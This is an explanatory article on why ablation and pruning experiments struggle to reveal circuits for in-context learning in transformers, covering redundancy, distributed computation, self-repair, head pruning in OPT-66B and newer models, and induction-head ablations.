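# Redundancy and distributed computation as obstacles to circuit analysis of in-context learning

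## In-context learning, circuits and what an ablation tests

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task that its prompt specifies, with no change to the model's weights. Most often the prompt specifies the task through a few worked examples followed by a query, and the model's continuation is its answer. Here is a short prompt of that kind:

```
The film dragged and the seats were hard -> bar
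We sang all the way home -> foo
My parcel arrived in pieces -> bar
The garden smelled of jasmine -> foo
I slept badly and missed the train ->
```

A model that has learned the task continues with "bar". *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies prompts in this format. Because the labels are invented, no training text could have taught a model that "foo" goes with pleasant experiences and "bar" with unpleasant ones, so the model has to infer the rule from the examples above the query. Other researchers prompt with pairs of words, such as a word and its opposite or a country and its capital.

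Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts, and want to know which parts carry out in-context learning. Their usual method, ablation, resembles lesion studies in neuroscience. They remove a part, run the model again and see what breaks. When nothing breaks, the part may still have been contributing to the answer, though the natural conclusion is that the model did not need it. This result can arise in at least four ways, and in three of them the part was contributing.

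### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and carries forward a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this vector is the sum of the token's embedding and the output of every earlier layer. A later component can therefore remove what an earlier one added only by adding the negative of it.

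Two sorts of component add to the stream. An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It gives each earlier position a weight, mixes what it finds there in those proportions, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream at the current position. A feed-forward layer (the literature also says MLP, for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and moves nothing between positions. Each layer of the model holds several heads working in parallel and one feed-forward layer. In the notation of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, the stream after layer ℓ is

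h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_ℓj

where m_ℓ is the output of the feed-forward layer and a_ℓj the output of head j. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI on which much of the early work rests, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 heads in all. Llama 2 7B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 1,024.

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix to produce one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. Since the stream is a sum and the multiplication is linear, an answer's logit is also a sum, with one term per component, as long as the rescaling factor stays fixed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) both build on this decomposition. If a head adds 0.2 to the right answer,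 its term in that answer's logit is 0.2. The decomposition also makes removing a component look like the obvious experiment, since one can take away its term and measure the change in the logit.

A convenient score for such experiments is the margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of its rival. For one-token answers, this equals the difference between their logits. Gao and Gao give the margin in nats (natural-log units). At a margin of 2 nats, the correct label is about seven times as probable as its rival.

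### Two kinds of head and two measures of learning

Most research on in-context learning concerns two kinds of attention head. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, which makes the model more likely to continue [A][B] … [A] with [B]. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which writes information about the preceding token into each position.

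A function-vector head is an attention head whose output compactly encodes the task shown by the examples in a prompt. Todd and colleagues found these heads by copying head outputs from prompts with correct examples into prompts with shuffled answers and checking which copies restored the correct answer.

Two measures of in-context learning are also easy to confuse because papers have used that name for both. Few-shot accuracy is the share of queries that a model answers correctly after a few worked examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) give the model ten examples and one query, and average over 19 tasks. The older measure, which they call the token-loss difference, is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of ordinary text than the 50th. It comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues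 (2022), who chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily. They found a difference of roughly 0.4 nats in models of many sizes after an early stage of training, which means the model typically gives the later token about one and a half times the probability it gives the earlier one.

A model's predictions can improve late in a text for many reasons besides working out a task, such as a name that keeps recurring. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing the same heads can change one measure of in-context learning a lot and the other hardly at all. A claim that a head "matters for in-context learning" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

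### What researchers ask of a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is not few-shot in-context learning, but the definitions that came out of the work apply generally. On sentences like this one, the right name's logit is on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and the model prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. The circuit they identified contains 26 attention heads.

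To run a circuit on its own, Wang and colleagues switch off every head outside it and leave the feed-forward layers intact. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average gap between the two names' logits. They then require the circuit to meet three criteria.

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. "Interpretability in the Wild" reports a difference of 0.46, so its circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance.

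A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and answers correctly if either one works. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentions only one omits half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore require the circuit C and the model M to perform similarly when the same components are removed from both: for every subset K of C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. If C is one of the two parallel circuits and K is all of C, nothing remains of C, but the model still answers correctly using the other circuit. The resulting difference shows that C is incomplete.

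Minimality requires that the circuit C contain no unnecessary components. For every component v, there should be some subset K of C such that removing v after K makes a large difference, |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|. Without K, redundant components would fail the test. If C includes both parallel circuits, removing a component of the first changes nothing while the second still runs, but makes a large difference once the second has been removed.

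The circuit of Wang and colleagues passed the minimality test, though some heads barely passed, with the smallest contributing around 1% of the original gap. The circuit did worse on completeness. Removing random subsets K or whole classes of heads produced no serious mismatch, but a greedy search found subsets that produced mismatches of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. They also tried a simpler circuit that lacked several classes of head. Its faithfulness error was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but random removals readily showed that it was incomplete. A good faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has found all the relevant heads, and it is weakest when heads are redundant.

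Much of the literature uses a weaker standard than this. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, remark that researchers typically claim only to have found a circuit that suffices, not the smallest one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a stricter standard. It divides a model into pieces of its weight matrices instead of heads, and requires that removing any combination of the pieces that are unimportant for a given input leave the output unchanged. Removing them all at once is an easier test to pass, because two pieces that push the output in opposite directions can cancel and both appear unimportant. Checking every combination would take far too many runs, so the method samples some at random and searches for others that disrupt the output as much as possible.

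### What an ablation measures

Ablating a component means replacing its output during a run. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with its output on another input. The choice can change the measured effect. If a head adds 1.4 to the right answer on one prompt and 1.0 on average over all prompts, zero ablation on that prompt removes 1.4, while mean ablation removes only 0.4.

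Zero is an arbitrary value to substitute for a head's output. Wang and colleagues suggest that later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant offset, and they found zero ablation noisy in practice. Yin and Steinhardt also prefer mean ablation, because zeros can push a model into states unlike any it normally enters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments but repeats them with mean ablation as a check. It also lists two other options: replacing the output with the constant that minimises the model's loss, and adding random noise to the input embeddings.

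Mean and resample ablation can miss useful components because they leave in place whatever the prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping activations between a sentence about the leader of Germany and one about the leader of America. The swap finds components that handle which leader it is, but misses any that register that the answer should be a country, since both prompts need that equally. A head that does the same useful thing on every prompt can therefore show no effect under mean ablation. How much this matters seems to depend on the question. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared three replacement values for components with large contributions, and the shares of predictions that changed differed by at most seven percentage points.

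An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect, which is the whole change in the answer's score when one replaces the component's output and recomputes everything downstream. This total combines the direct effect, which is what the component's own output adds to the score, with the effect it has through later components. McGrath and colleagues put the distinction in the language of causal inference. To isolate the direct effect, one makes the same replacement but resets all the other components to the values they had in the intact run.

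A component's direct and total effects can differ widely in either direction. The head that supplies an induction head with the preceding token acts at an earlier position in the text, so its direct effect on the answer is zero, although removing it may ruin the prediction. The total effect can be larger because an ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also disrupt other components that depend on it. The total effect can be smaller when later components make up for the loss.

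### Necessary and sufficient components

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, meaning that the model fails without it. To test whether a component is sufficient, researchers run the model on a corrupted prompt that makes it fail, replace the component's output with its output from a good prompt, and check whether the right answer returns. Both experiments are forms of activation patching, which overwrites activations in one run with values saved from another.

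Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that corrupting components and restoring them can give opposite results. In the first circuit, the model needs both A and B. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so the necessity test finds both, but restoring only one has no effect because the other is still corrupt. In the second, either A or B is enough, so restoring either one brings the answer back and corrupting only one changes nothing. The necessity test therefore misses redundant components, at least when applied to one component at a time.

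Sufficiency tests can also be overinterpreted. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to patching a set of components, seeing the output change, and concluding that the set is the mechanism, because other pathways might have produced the same change. For example, to test function vectors, Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of ten heads in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and added the sum to the residual stream on prompts with no examples. Accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, on queries that the model could answer when it had ten examples. This is good evidence that the summed vector can trigger the task, but it does not show whether the model would fail without those ten heads when the prompt includes examples.

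Ranking components by the size of their contribution doesn't reliably identify a sufficient set either. *Through the Looking Glass* searched a model of 46,080 components for the smallest set that reproduces a given prediction when all other components are set to zero, and typically found a set of eight. On 115 predictions where the search succeeded, the eight components with the largest contributions reproduced the prediction 7% of the time, and eight random components never did. This is probably because the large contributors depend on input from smaller ones.

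### Four reasons why removing a head may change little

The table gives margins for an imaginary model in four situations. In each, a researcher removes one head and sees little or no change.

| Situation | Margin, all heads present | Margin without one head | What a further test would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head is unused | 2.0 | 2.0 | Removing it along with any other heads adds nothing to the loss |
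| The head is redundant | 2.0 | 2.0 | Removing its partner as well leaves 0 |
| The work is distributed | 1.0 | 0.8 | Each further removal costs another 0.2, and the answer flips at the sixth |
| Later components repair the loss | 2.0 | 1.5 | Removing the head while holding later heads at their original outputs leaves 0 |

An unused head adds nothing, and other components supply the full 2.0. A null result suggests this explanation, but only for the task and prompts tested, since a head that is unused when the model classifies sentences by sentiment may contribute when it translates.

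In the redundant case, two heads each supply 2 logits to a readout that passes on at most 2. With both heads present, the readout receives 4 logits and outputs 2. Removing one head leaves the output at 2, and removing both reduces it to 0. The cap represents any kind of saturation, where extra evidence stops making a difference.

Something like this may explain a result in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), which studies a language model whose feed-forward units compute logical operations. One unit distinguishes function words from content words, and ablating its output changed predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat. Deleting the whole direction in which many units write the same distinction harmed predictions 148 times as much as deleting a random direction of equal size. The paper attributes this to redundancy. These two results are equally consistent with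 a distributed computation, because removing one of many tiny contributions to a sum also has little effect. The better evidence for redundancy is that removing a whole block of units harmed predictions more than the sum of the effects of removing each unit separately, as expected if the units are interchangeable but not if their contributions simply add.

In the distributed case, ten heads each add 0.2 to the right answer, which scores 2.0 against a rival's 1.0. Removing one head lowers the margin from 1.0 to 0.8. No other head makes up for the missing 0.2, so the losses accumulate until the fifth removal leaves the two answers level and the sixth puts the rival ahead. Gao and Gao report similar figures for the real models they examined, where no head directly contributes more than 0.2 nats, so an answer worth 1.3 nats needs contributions from at least seven heads.

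How visible such heads are depends on the score. The margin falls by the same 0.2 with each removal, but a researcher who records only whether the answer is right sees no effect from the first four removals, a tie at the fifth, and then a collapse. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about two errors this invites: dismissing the early heads as irrelevant and crediting the last one with the whole effect.

In the fourth case, removing a head that adds 2 leads a later head to contribute 1.5 more, so the total falls by only 0.5. The removed head's direct effect was 2 and its total effect 0.5. This is self-repair, a change in later components that offsets part of the loss. Wang and colleagues observed it when they removed all the heads that normally copy the right name into the answer. The logit gap fell by just 5%, and other heads had taken over the copying.

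Self-repair and redundancy can both make an ablation appear to have little effect. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as "or" circuits, in which either part is enough. A redundant head produces the same output whether or not the other head is ablated, while a head that repairs a loss changes its output, so recording that output before and after the ablation can distinguish the two. Real cases may fall in between. Of the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues singled out, four already behaved much like the main heads before any ablation.

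So a null result for one head is compatible with all four situations. In two of them the margin drops by 0.2 or 0.5, but a drop that small is hard to detect when the score varies from prompt to prompt, and all four look identical if one counts only right answers. McGrath and colleagues caution against treating a component as unimportant because its ablation does little. It is equally unsafe to conclude that heads back one another up because a model survives the loss of many of them, since those heads may have had nothing to do with the task. Each situation needs its own follow-up, and researchers cannot distinguish the four using only single ablations.

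Sometimes an ablation raises performance. Gao and Gao describe about two dozen heads that write against whichever label the model saw last. Removing them nearly triples the margin but biases the model towards that label. The measure can also mislead. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most heads other than induction heads in small models without feed-forward layers increased the token-loss difference. They attribute this to the damage making ordinary prediction worse, which left more for copying from context to contribute. Heads that work against the answer can also produce a null result when a researcher removes several heads at once. If one head adds 1 to the margin and another subtracts 1, removing both leaves the margin unchanged.

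## Pruning most attention heads from a large model

Removing one attention head at a time cannot distinguish a head that does nothing from one whose work another head can take over. Removing thousands together seems to give stronger evidence, because any backups removed with them can no longer compensate. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022, presented at ACL 2023), Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that they could remove about 70% of the attention heads in OPT-66B, Meta's 66-billion-parameter language model, with little loss of accuracy.

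The result is much stronger evidence that a minority of heads performs the computation than that heads can substitute for one another.

### Scoring 4,608 heads

OPT-66B has 64 layers with 72 attention heads each, or 4,608 heads in all. The direct way to score a component is to ablate it and measure how far accuracy falls. Bansal and colleagues did this for the 64 feed-forward layers, but doing it for the heads would have taken too much computation. They used 14 tasks, including school science questions, commonsense completions and reading comprehension, and ran each with zero, one and five worked examples in the prompt. Scoring every head separately in every setting would have taken more than 190,000 evaluations.

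They estimated the effect of each removal from a gradient instead. The importance of head h on a task is

I_h = E | A_h · ∂L/∂A_h |

where A_h is the head's output, L is the loss on the correct answer (the average negative log-probability of its tokens) and E is the average over the task's prompts. The derivative gives the rate at which the loss changes as the output changes. If the loss were linear in the output, setting the output to zero would change the loss by exactly −A_h · ∂L/∂A_h, so the score estimates how much an ablation would matter. One forward and one backward pass over the data yield it for every head at once.

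The estimate is only good for small changes made while every other head is in place, and it can fail when heads are redundant. In the imaginary model above, slightly weakening either head of the redundant pair changes nothing, so the derivative is zero and both heads score zero, even though removing both would hurt the model.

The absolute value causes a different problem, because a head that pushes the model towards wrong answers scores as high as one that helps. In *SEAL*, Lee, Seok and colleagues (2025) found such heads in LongChat-7B, a model built for long inputs, when they removed single heads and tested how well the model could find a number in a long text. Accuracy rose or fell by roughly 20 points or more, depending on the head. Pruning by absolute score would tend to keep the harmful heads until late.

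Both the score and the idea of pruning heads came from earlier work. In 2019, Michel and colleagues and Voita and colleagues each removed heads from translation models with little loss in performance, and Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) summarise the work that followed as showing that up to 90% of the heads in such models can be removed. But those models were trained only on translation, whereas OPT-66B is a general language model that gets its task from the prompt.

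### What OPT-66B could lose

For each task and each number of examples, Bansal and colleagues ranked the heads from least to most important. They set the outputs of the lowest-ranked 10% to zero, measured accuracy, zeroed the next 10%, and so on, without recomputing the ranking.

Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads were removed. Those roughly 3,200 heads held nearly a quarter of the model's parameters, and about 1,380 heads remained. Most individual tasks followed a similar curve, but zero-shot accuracy on WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to) and CB (judging whether a text commits its author to a claim) was higher after the removal of 70% of the heads than before. On MultiRC, a reading test, even the intact model scored poorly.

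The feed-forward layers were harder to remove without losing accuracy than the attention heads. Without worked examples in the prompt, average accuracy held until about 20% of the feed-forward layers (13 of 64) were removed. With examples, accuracy began to fall sharply after 10%. On WSC and MultiRC, removing a single feed-forward layer could raise or lower accuracy by up to 20 points.

Part of this contrast comes from the size of the units, since one feed-forward layer in OPT-66B has as many parameters as 144 heads, and more might have been removable if the layers had been divided into smaller pieces. But a comparison of whole sublayers also suggests that attention is more redundant. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) reports that skipping attention sublayers in Llama 2 until 66% remained lowered average benchmark performance by 1.8%, while skipping feed-forward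 sublayers to the same extent lowered it by 13.1%.

Removing heads and feed-forward layers together cost OPT-66B a few points of average accuracy:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Heads removed | Feed-forward layers removed | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% | 5 points |
| One | 70% | 10% | 6 points |
| Five | 60% | 20% | 4 points |

### Do different tasks need the same heads?

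If most of the discarded heads are useless for in-context learning in general, their rankings should be similar across tasks. Bansal and colleagues compared rankings using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For the same task with different numbers of examples, the average coefficient was 0.39 between the zero-shot and one-shot rankings, 0.37 between zero-shot and five-shot, and 0.41 between one-shot and five-shot. These rankings agree well beyond chance but still differ substantially. The zero-shot ranking differs from the other two only slightly more than they differ from each other.

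Every pair of tasks also had a positive correlation. Two short commonsense tests, COPA and WinoGrande, each had their lowest zero-shot correlation, 0.13, with ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension test with long passages. Even so, ReCoRD's most important 30% of heads overlapped by 71% with COPA's and by 76% with WinoGrande's, compared with the 30% expected by chance. An overlap of 71% would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.37 if the order were otherwise random, so the order of the less important heads, which pruning removes first, must differ greatly between these tasks.

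A more practical test is to prune heads for one task using another task's ranking. On COPA, WinoGrande and ReCoRD without examples, Bansal and colleagues could remove the first 50% of heads with almost no loss in performance, whichever of the rankings they used. At 70%, using ReCoRD's ranking caused a sharp drop on COPA and WinoGrande. The drop was smaller with one example in the prompt and disappeared with five. A ranking averaged over all 14 tasks also worked well on MathQA, a mathematics test not included in the average, but less well on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. It looks as if roughly half the heads are dispensable for many tasks of this kind, and whether the next fifth can be removed depends more on the task.

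Surprisingly, at 70% pruning, performance on ReCoRD was better with the averaged ranking than with ReCoRD's own. An accurate importance score would not produce that result, so the order of removal was probably some way from the best one.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the important heads were induction heads. They fed the model random token sequences repeated four times and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching). They separately measured how much each head raised the probability of the token it attended to (copying). Only a small set of heads, all in the upper half of the model, scored highly on prefix matching. When the researchers pruned heads from least to most important, the model kept most of its total prefix-matching score through the first 20% of removals, and the score fell steeply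 only after 40%. The copying score fell steadily from the start, so many unimportant heads can copy too.

Induction heads therefore tend to rank as important, more so when the prompt contains examples. But this is an overlap between two scores, and the researchers did not test the effect of removing the induction heads. The decline after 40% also suggests that the model had already lost much of its prefix matching by the 70% mark, when its average accuracy was still nearly intact.

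### What the flat curve establishes

Bansal and colleagues conclude that "only a core nucleus" of heads and feed-forward layers seems important for in-context learning. This is a claim about concentration: importance is not evenly spread over the model. The pruning curve supports it, since 1,380 heads kept most of the accuracy of 4,608. The core is nonetheless enormous by the standards of circuit analysis. It has more heads than the whole of Llama 2 7B, and about fifty times as many as the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for choosing between two names. (Yin and Steinhardt later found that a much smaller group, the top 2%, matters most for few-shot accuracy.)

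The experiment provides less information about the removed heads. Because accuracy did not fall, they cannot together have held the only copy of something these tasks need. They may have been idle, the surviving heads may duplicate their work, or self-repair may have offset the loss. Pruning papers often call any head redundant if the model does as well without it, which does not distinguish these cases. Showing that the removed heads duplicate the core would require putting them back, removing the core and finding that the model still works. Bansal and colleagues did not run this test, since they pruned heads only from the bottom of the ranking.

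Another possibility is that the discarded heads were contributing all along. Suppose a model has 100 heads, of which 30 add 0.05 each to the right answer's logit and 70 add 0.01 each, while a rival answer has a logit of 1.0. The right answer starts at 2.2, a margin of 1.2. Removing the weakest 70 heads lowers it to 1.5, a margin of 0.5, so the model still answers correctly and its accuracy doesn't change, even though those heads supplied nearly a third of the right answer's logit. Removing the smallest contributors first and counting right answers is one of the least sensitive ways to detect a computation spread over many weak heads, and accuracy was the only measure Bansal and colleagues used on their tasks.

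The choice of tasks also makes the test less sensitive. Several tasks offer only two answers, so guessing earns about 50%, and a model that starts near that level has little room to fall. Average accuracy over the 14 tasks can also stay level while accuracy rises on some and drops on others. The paper counts zero-shot runs as in-context learning, which is reasonable because the prompt still sets the task, but these runs cannot show how a model learns from worked examples. The natural measure of that is the gain in accuracy from adding examples. A level five-shot curve does not show how much of the accuracy the model would have had without the examples.

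The model may be able to spare more or fewer than 70% of its heads. Bansal and colleagues note that their greedy procedure is known to underestimate this number, and that other researchers recompute the scores after each removal. Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, add that removing heads can change the overall magnitude of the representations passed to later layers, which they correct with an adjustable scaling factor. This change in magnitude may cause some of the collapse beyond 70%, in which case a corrected model could lose more heads before collapsing.

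However, OPT-66B may have had unusually many heads it didn't need. Bansal and colleagues take their results as a sign that large language models are undertrained for in-context learning. If so, a better-trained model might use more of its heads, and the 70% figure would not hold for transformers generally.

### Removing heads at random

Bansal and colleagues report no control in which they removed the same number of heads at random. This is a serious gap because if they could remove 70% of the heads in any order, the ranking would carry no information. The heads would look broadly interchangeable, and there would be no core.

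Other experiments suggest what such a control might have shown. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) removed 70 heads that its method had identified as copying names. Accuracy on a name-copying task fell from 100% to 13%, while removing 70 random heads did not reduce accuracy. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast in the same model after removing far fewer heads. Removing the five most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, cut performance by about 41%, while removing five random heads cut it by 6%. Removing a few random heads is therefore a weak test. Five heads drawn at random from 1,024 will almost always miss the five that matter, so the model can tolerate their removal even when a few other heads are vital.

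Larger removals are more informative. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) gave every head in three older models an on-off switch. With the weights frozen, they trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on Wikipedia text. They compared this with removing the same number of heads at random, averaged over five draws. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better).

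| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity, intact | Chosen heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 |

Removing a well-chosen 61% of GPT-2 XL's heads slightly improved its performance, whereas removing a random 61% made its performance collapse. If the heads were largely interchangeable, the choice would have mattered much less. This favours the view that the computation is concentrated in particular heads, although random removal may also do more damage to the scale of the representations. The slight improvement is less remarkable because the switches were trained on the same kind of text as the test.

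Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not measure few-shot accuracy, but their tests of memorization show that the discarded heads had been active. Given the first 16 tokens of each passage, the intact GPT-2 XL could reproduce 5,590 passages of its training data word for word, while the pruned model could reproduce 315. On such passages, the gap between the logits of the two most likely tokens fell from 7.68 to 3.86, and on other text from 2.02 to 1.76. Perplexity on Wikipedia had not shown any of this loss. The remaining heads also spread their attention much more widely after pruning, but the paper does not test whether this helped compensate for the missing heads.

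### Pruning newer models

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the 70% figure on OPT-66B or on a model from 2025 or 2026. The most similar experiments differ in which units were removed, how they were chosen, or how success was measured, and most found that less of the model could be removed without hurting performance.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, come closest. They took 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families and zeroed heads while the models answered MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with five worked examples in the prompt. On average they could zero about 12% of the heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the intact model's. The share ranged from under 6% in one version of Qwen2.5 7B to about 21% in one version of OLMo 2 7B. This does not refute the 70% figure, because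 they never tried to zero more than about 30% of the heads and they accepted only a very small loss of accuracy.

Because of how Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose heads, their result is better evidence about whether heads are idle than the OPT curve is. For most models, the best criterion was the size of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer, recalculated for every prompt. A head whose output is close to zero adds almost nothing directly, whatever the other heads are doing, so it is a good candidate for being unused on that prompt, though it may be used on others. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite earlier work on Llama 2 7B in which zeroing a head hurt performance by different amounts on text from Wikipedia and GitHub.

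Translation also allows little pruning. When Sia and colleagues trained switches on the heads of GPT-Neo 2.7B and BLOOM 3B for translation between English and French, only about 10% of the heads switched off. They found no small set of specialised translation heads, unlike in earlier models trained only to translate. They warn that the share of heads that can be pruned depends on the technique, and they trained the switches on prompts without examples. Still, damage is easier to notice when a model writes a whole sentence in another language than when it chooses between two options, which may explain some of the gap between 10% and 70%.

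Pruning whole units throughout a model, including parts of the feed-forward layers, does more harm. *CoCurve* (2026) compares three methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The intact model scored 47.8% on MMLU without examples and 50.8% with five. After 20% pruning with the best method, it scored 38.5% and 37.0%. The five examples therefore raised the intact model's score by 3 points but lowered the pruned model's by 1.5. The same reversal occurred with all three methods at all three levels of pruning. The original gain was small, and MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so this is only a hint that pruning can damage a model's use of examples separately from its knowledge.

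*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports the opposite pattern when half of a model's individual weights are removed. On open questions about a passage in Swahili, pruning lowered scores by 23.5 points with no example in the prompt and by 5.5 points with one. For Arabic, the drop shrank from 12.5 points to 1.0. A single example recovered most of the loss, perhaps because it showed the model what sort of answer to give. Removing scattered weights is so different from removing whole heads that neither result can be used to predict the other.

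The apparent harm from pruning layers also depends on the measure. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) notes that 20–30% of a model's layers can often be removed with only marginal harm to perplexity or zero-shot accuracy, but finds that such pruning severely disrupts the model's gains from longer reasoning. In some newer models, pruning substantially lowers even zero-shot accuracy. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026), one standard method removed a quarter of the layers of Qwen3 1.7B, and average zero-shot accuracy fell from 60.0% to 46.1%, even with a subsequent repair step.

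Anyone repeating the OPT experiment today would first have to decide what to count as a head, because in many current models several heads share one set of keys and values, the parts of the attention calculation that determine what a head can find and copy at earlier positions. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes such a group as a unit, choosing the one whose removal leaves the lowest perplexity. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) report the most recent few-shot experiment in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, they remove between 1% and 20% of the heads, starting with those that score highest as induction heads or function-vector heads rather than with the lowest-ranked.

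## Removing induction heads and function-vector heads

One way to test a theory of in-context learning is to remove the heads it identifies as essential and see whether the model fails. Such tests have produced conflicting results for induction heads. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reported that removing 3% of the heads brought accuracy on some few-shot tasks close to chance. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt reported that models with more than a billion parameters hardly need induction heads for few-shot tasks and depend on function-vector heads instead.

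These studies used different measures, tasks and models, which explains much of the conflict between their results. It remains unclear whether function-vector heads do a separate job or take over when induction heads are missing.

### The case from small models

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. Every ordinary model with at least two layers had a short phase early in training when induction heads formed and the token-loss difference rose sharply. This happened in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it is only a correlation, and they had about 15 snapshots of each large model. They note that other heads that combine information across layers may form in the same phase and contribute to the rise.

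In models of one to six layers, they also zeroed heads one at a time and recalculated the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts. In models without feed-forward layers, almost all of the difference came from induction heads. Ablation is especially informative in these models because all in-context learning has to come through the heads. The rest of the logits depends only on the current token.

Feed-forward layers destroy this simple relation because, as Olsson and colleagues warn, in-context learning is then no longer a sum of the heads' contributions. Removing a head with no meaningful role might disrupt some feed-forward neurons by shifting their input, which would make the head look important. Conversely, a feed-forward layer might draw on two heads but work reasonably well with one, so each would look dispensable when removed alone. They therefore consider the evidence that induction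 heads account for most in-context learning strong for small models without feed-forward layers and weaker for small models with them. They ran no ablations on their large models because the compute required grows faster than model size. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, still cites head ablations as causal evidence only for the model without feed-forward layers.

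The method of removing heads also matters. The experiment first ran the intact model and saved where every head attended, then zeroed one head while forcing the others to attend as before. Removing a head could change what later heads copied, but not where they attended. An induction head relies on an earlier head to find the right position, and this method hides the earlier head's contribution. The token-loss difference is also an awkward score, since it rose when most of the other heads were removed.

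*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) shows how hard single-head results are to interpret once a model has feed-forward layers. It removes the strongest induction head from small open models and tests how well they complete a repeated sequence. In three models, the damage was significantly greater than for 24 randomly chosen heads, but in the GPT-2 family the effect was weak or not significant. Removing the feed-forward layer at the same depth did as much damage or more. In a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, removing the layer changed the score by 2.16, and removing the head changed it by 1.41. Copying therefore depends on more than induction heads, though the comparison doesn't show that these heads are unimportant, because a whole feed-forward layer is much larger than one head.

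### Removing induction heads from larger models

Bansal and colleagues found that induction heads tend to rank as important in OPT-66B, but did not remove them. Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads in Llama 3 8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2 20B (2,304 heads), and measured few-shot accuracy instead of the token-loss difference. They ranked the heads by prefix matching, as Bansal and colleagues had, and mean-ablated the top 1% or 3%. As a control, they mean-ablated random heads, taking the same number from each layer.

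Several of the tasks are abstract enough that the model has to rely on the examples. In one, the model labels four letters "Foo" if they repeat in pairs, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they are random. In another, "Foo" marks a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" marks a piece of furniture followed by a profession. If the query is "mango shark", "mango monkey" cannot be among the examples, so the model has to recognise the categories rather than match identical words. The table gives accuracy in per cent with ten examples in the prompt. Guessing would give 50%.

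| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2 20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
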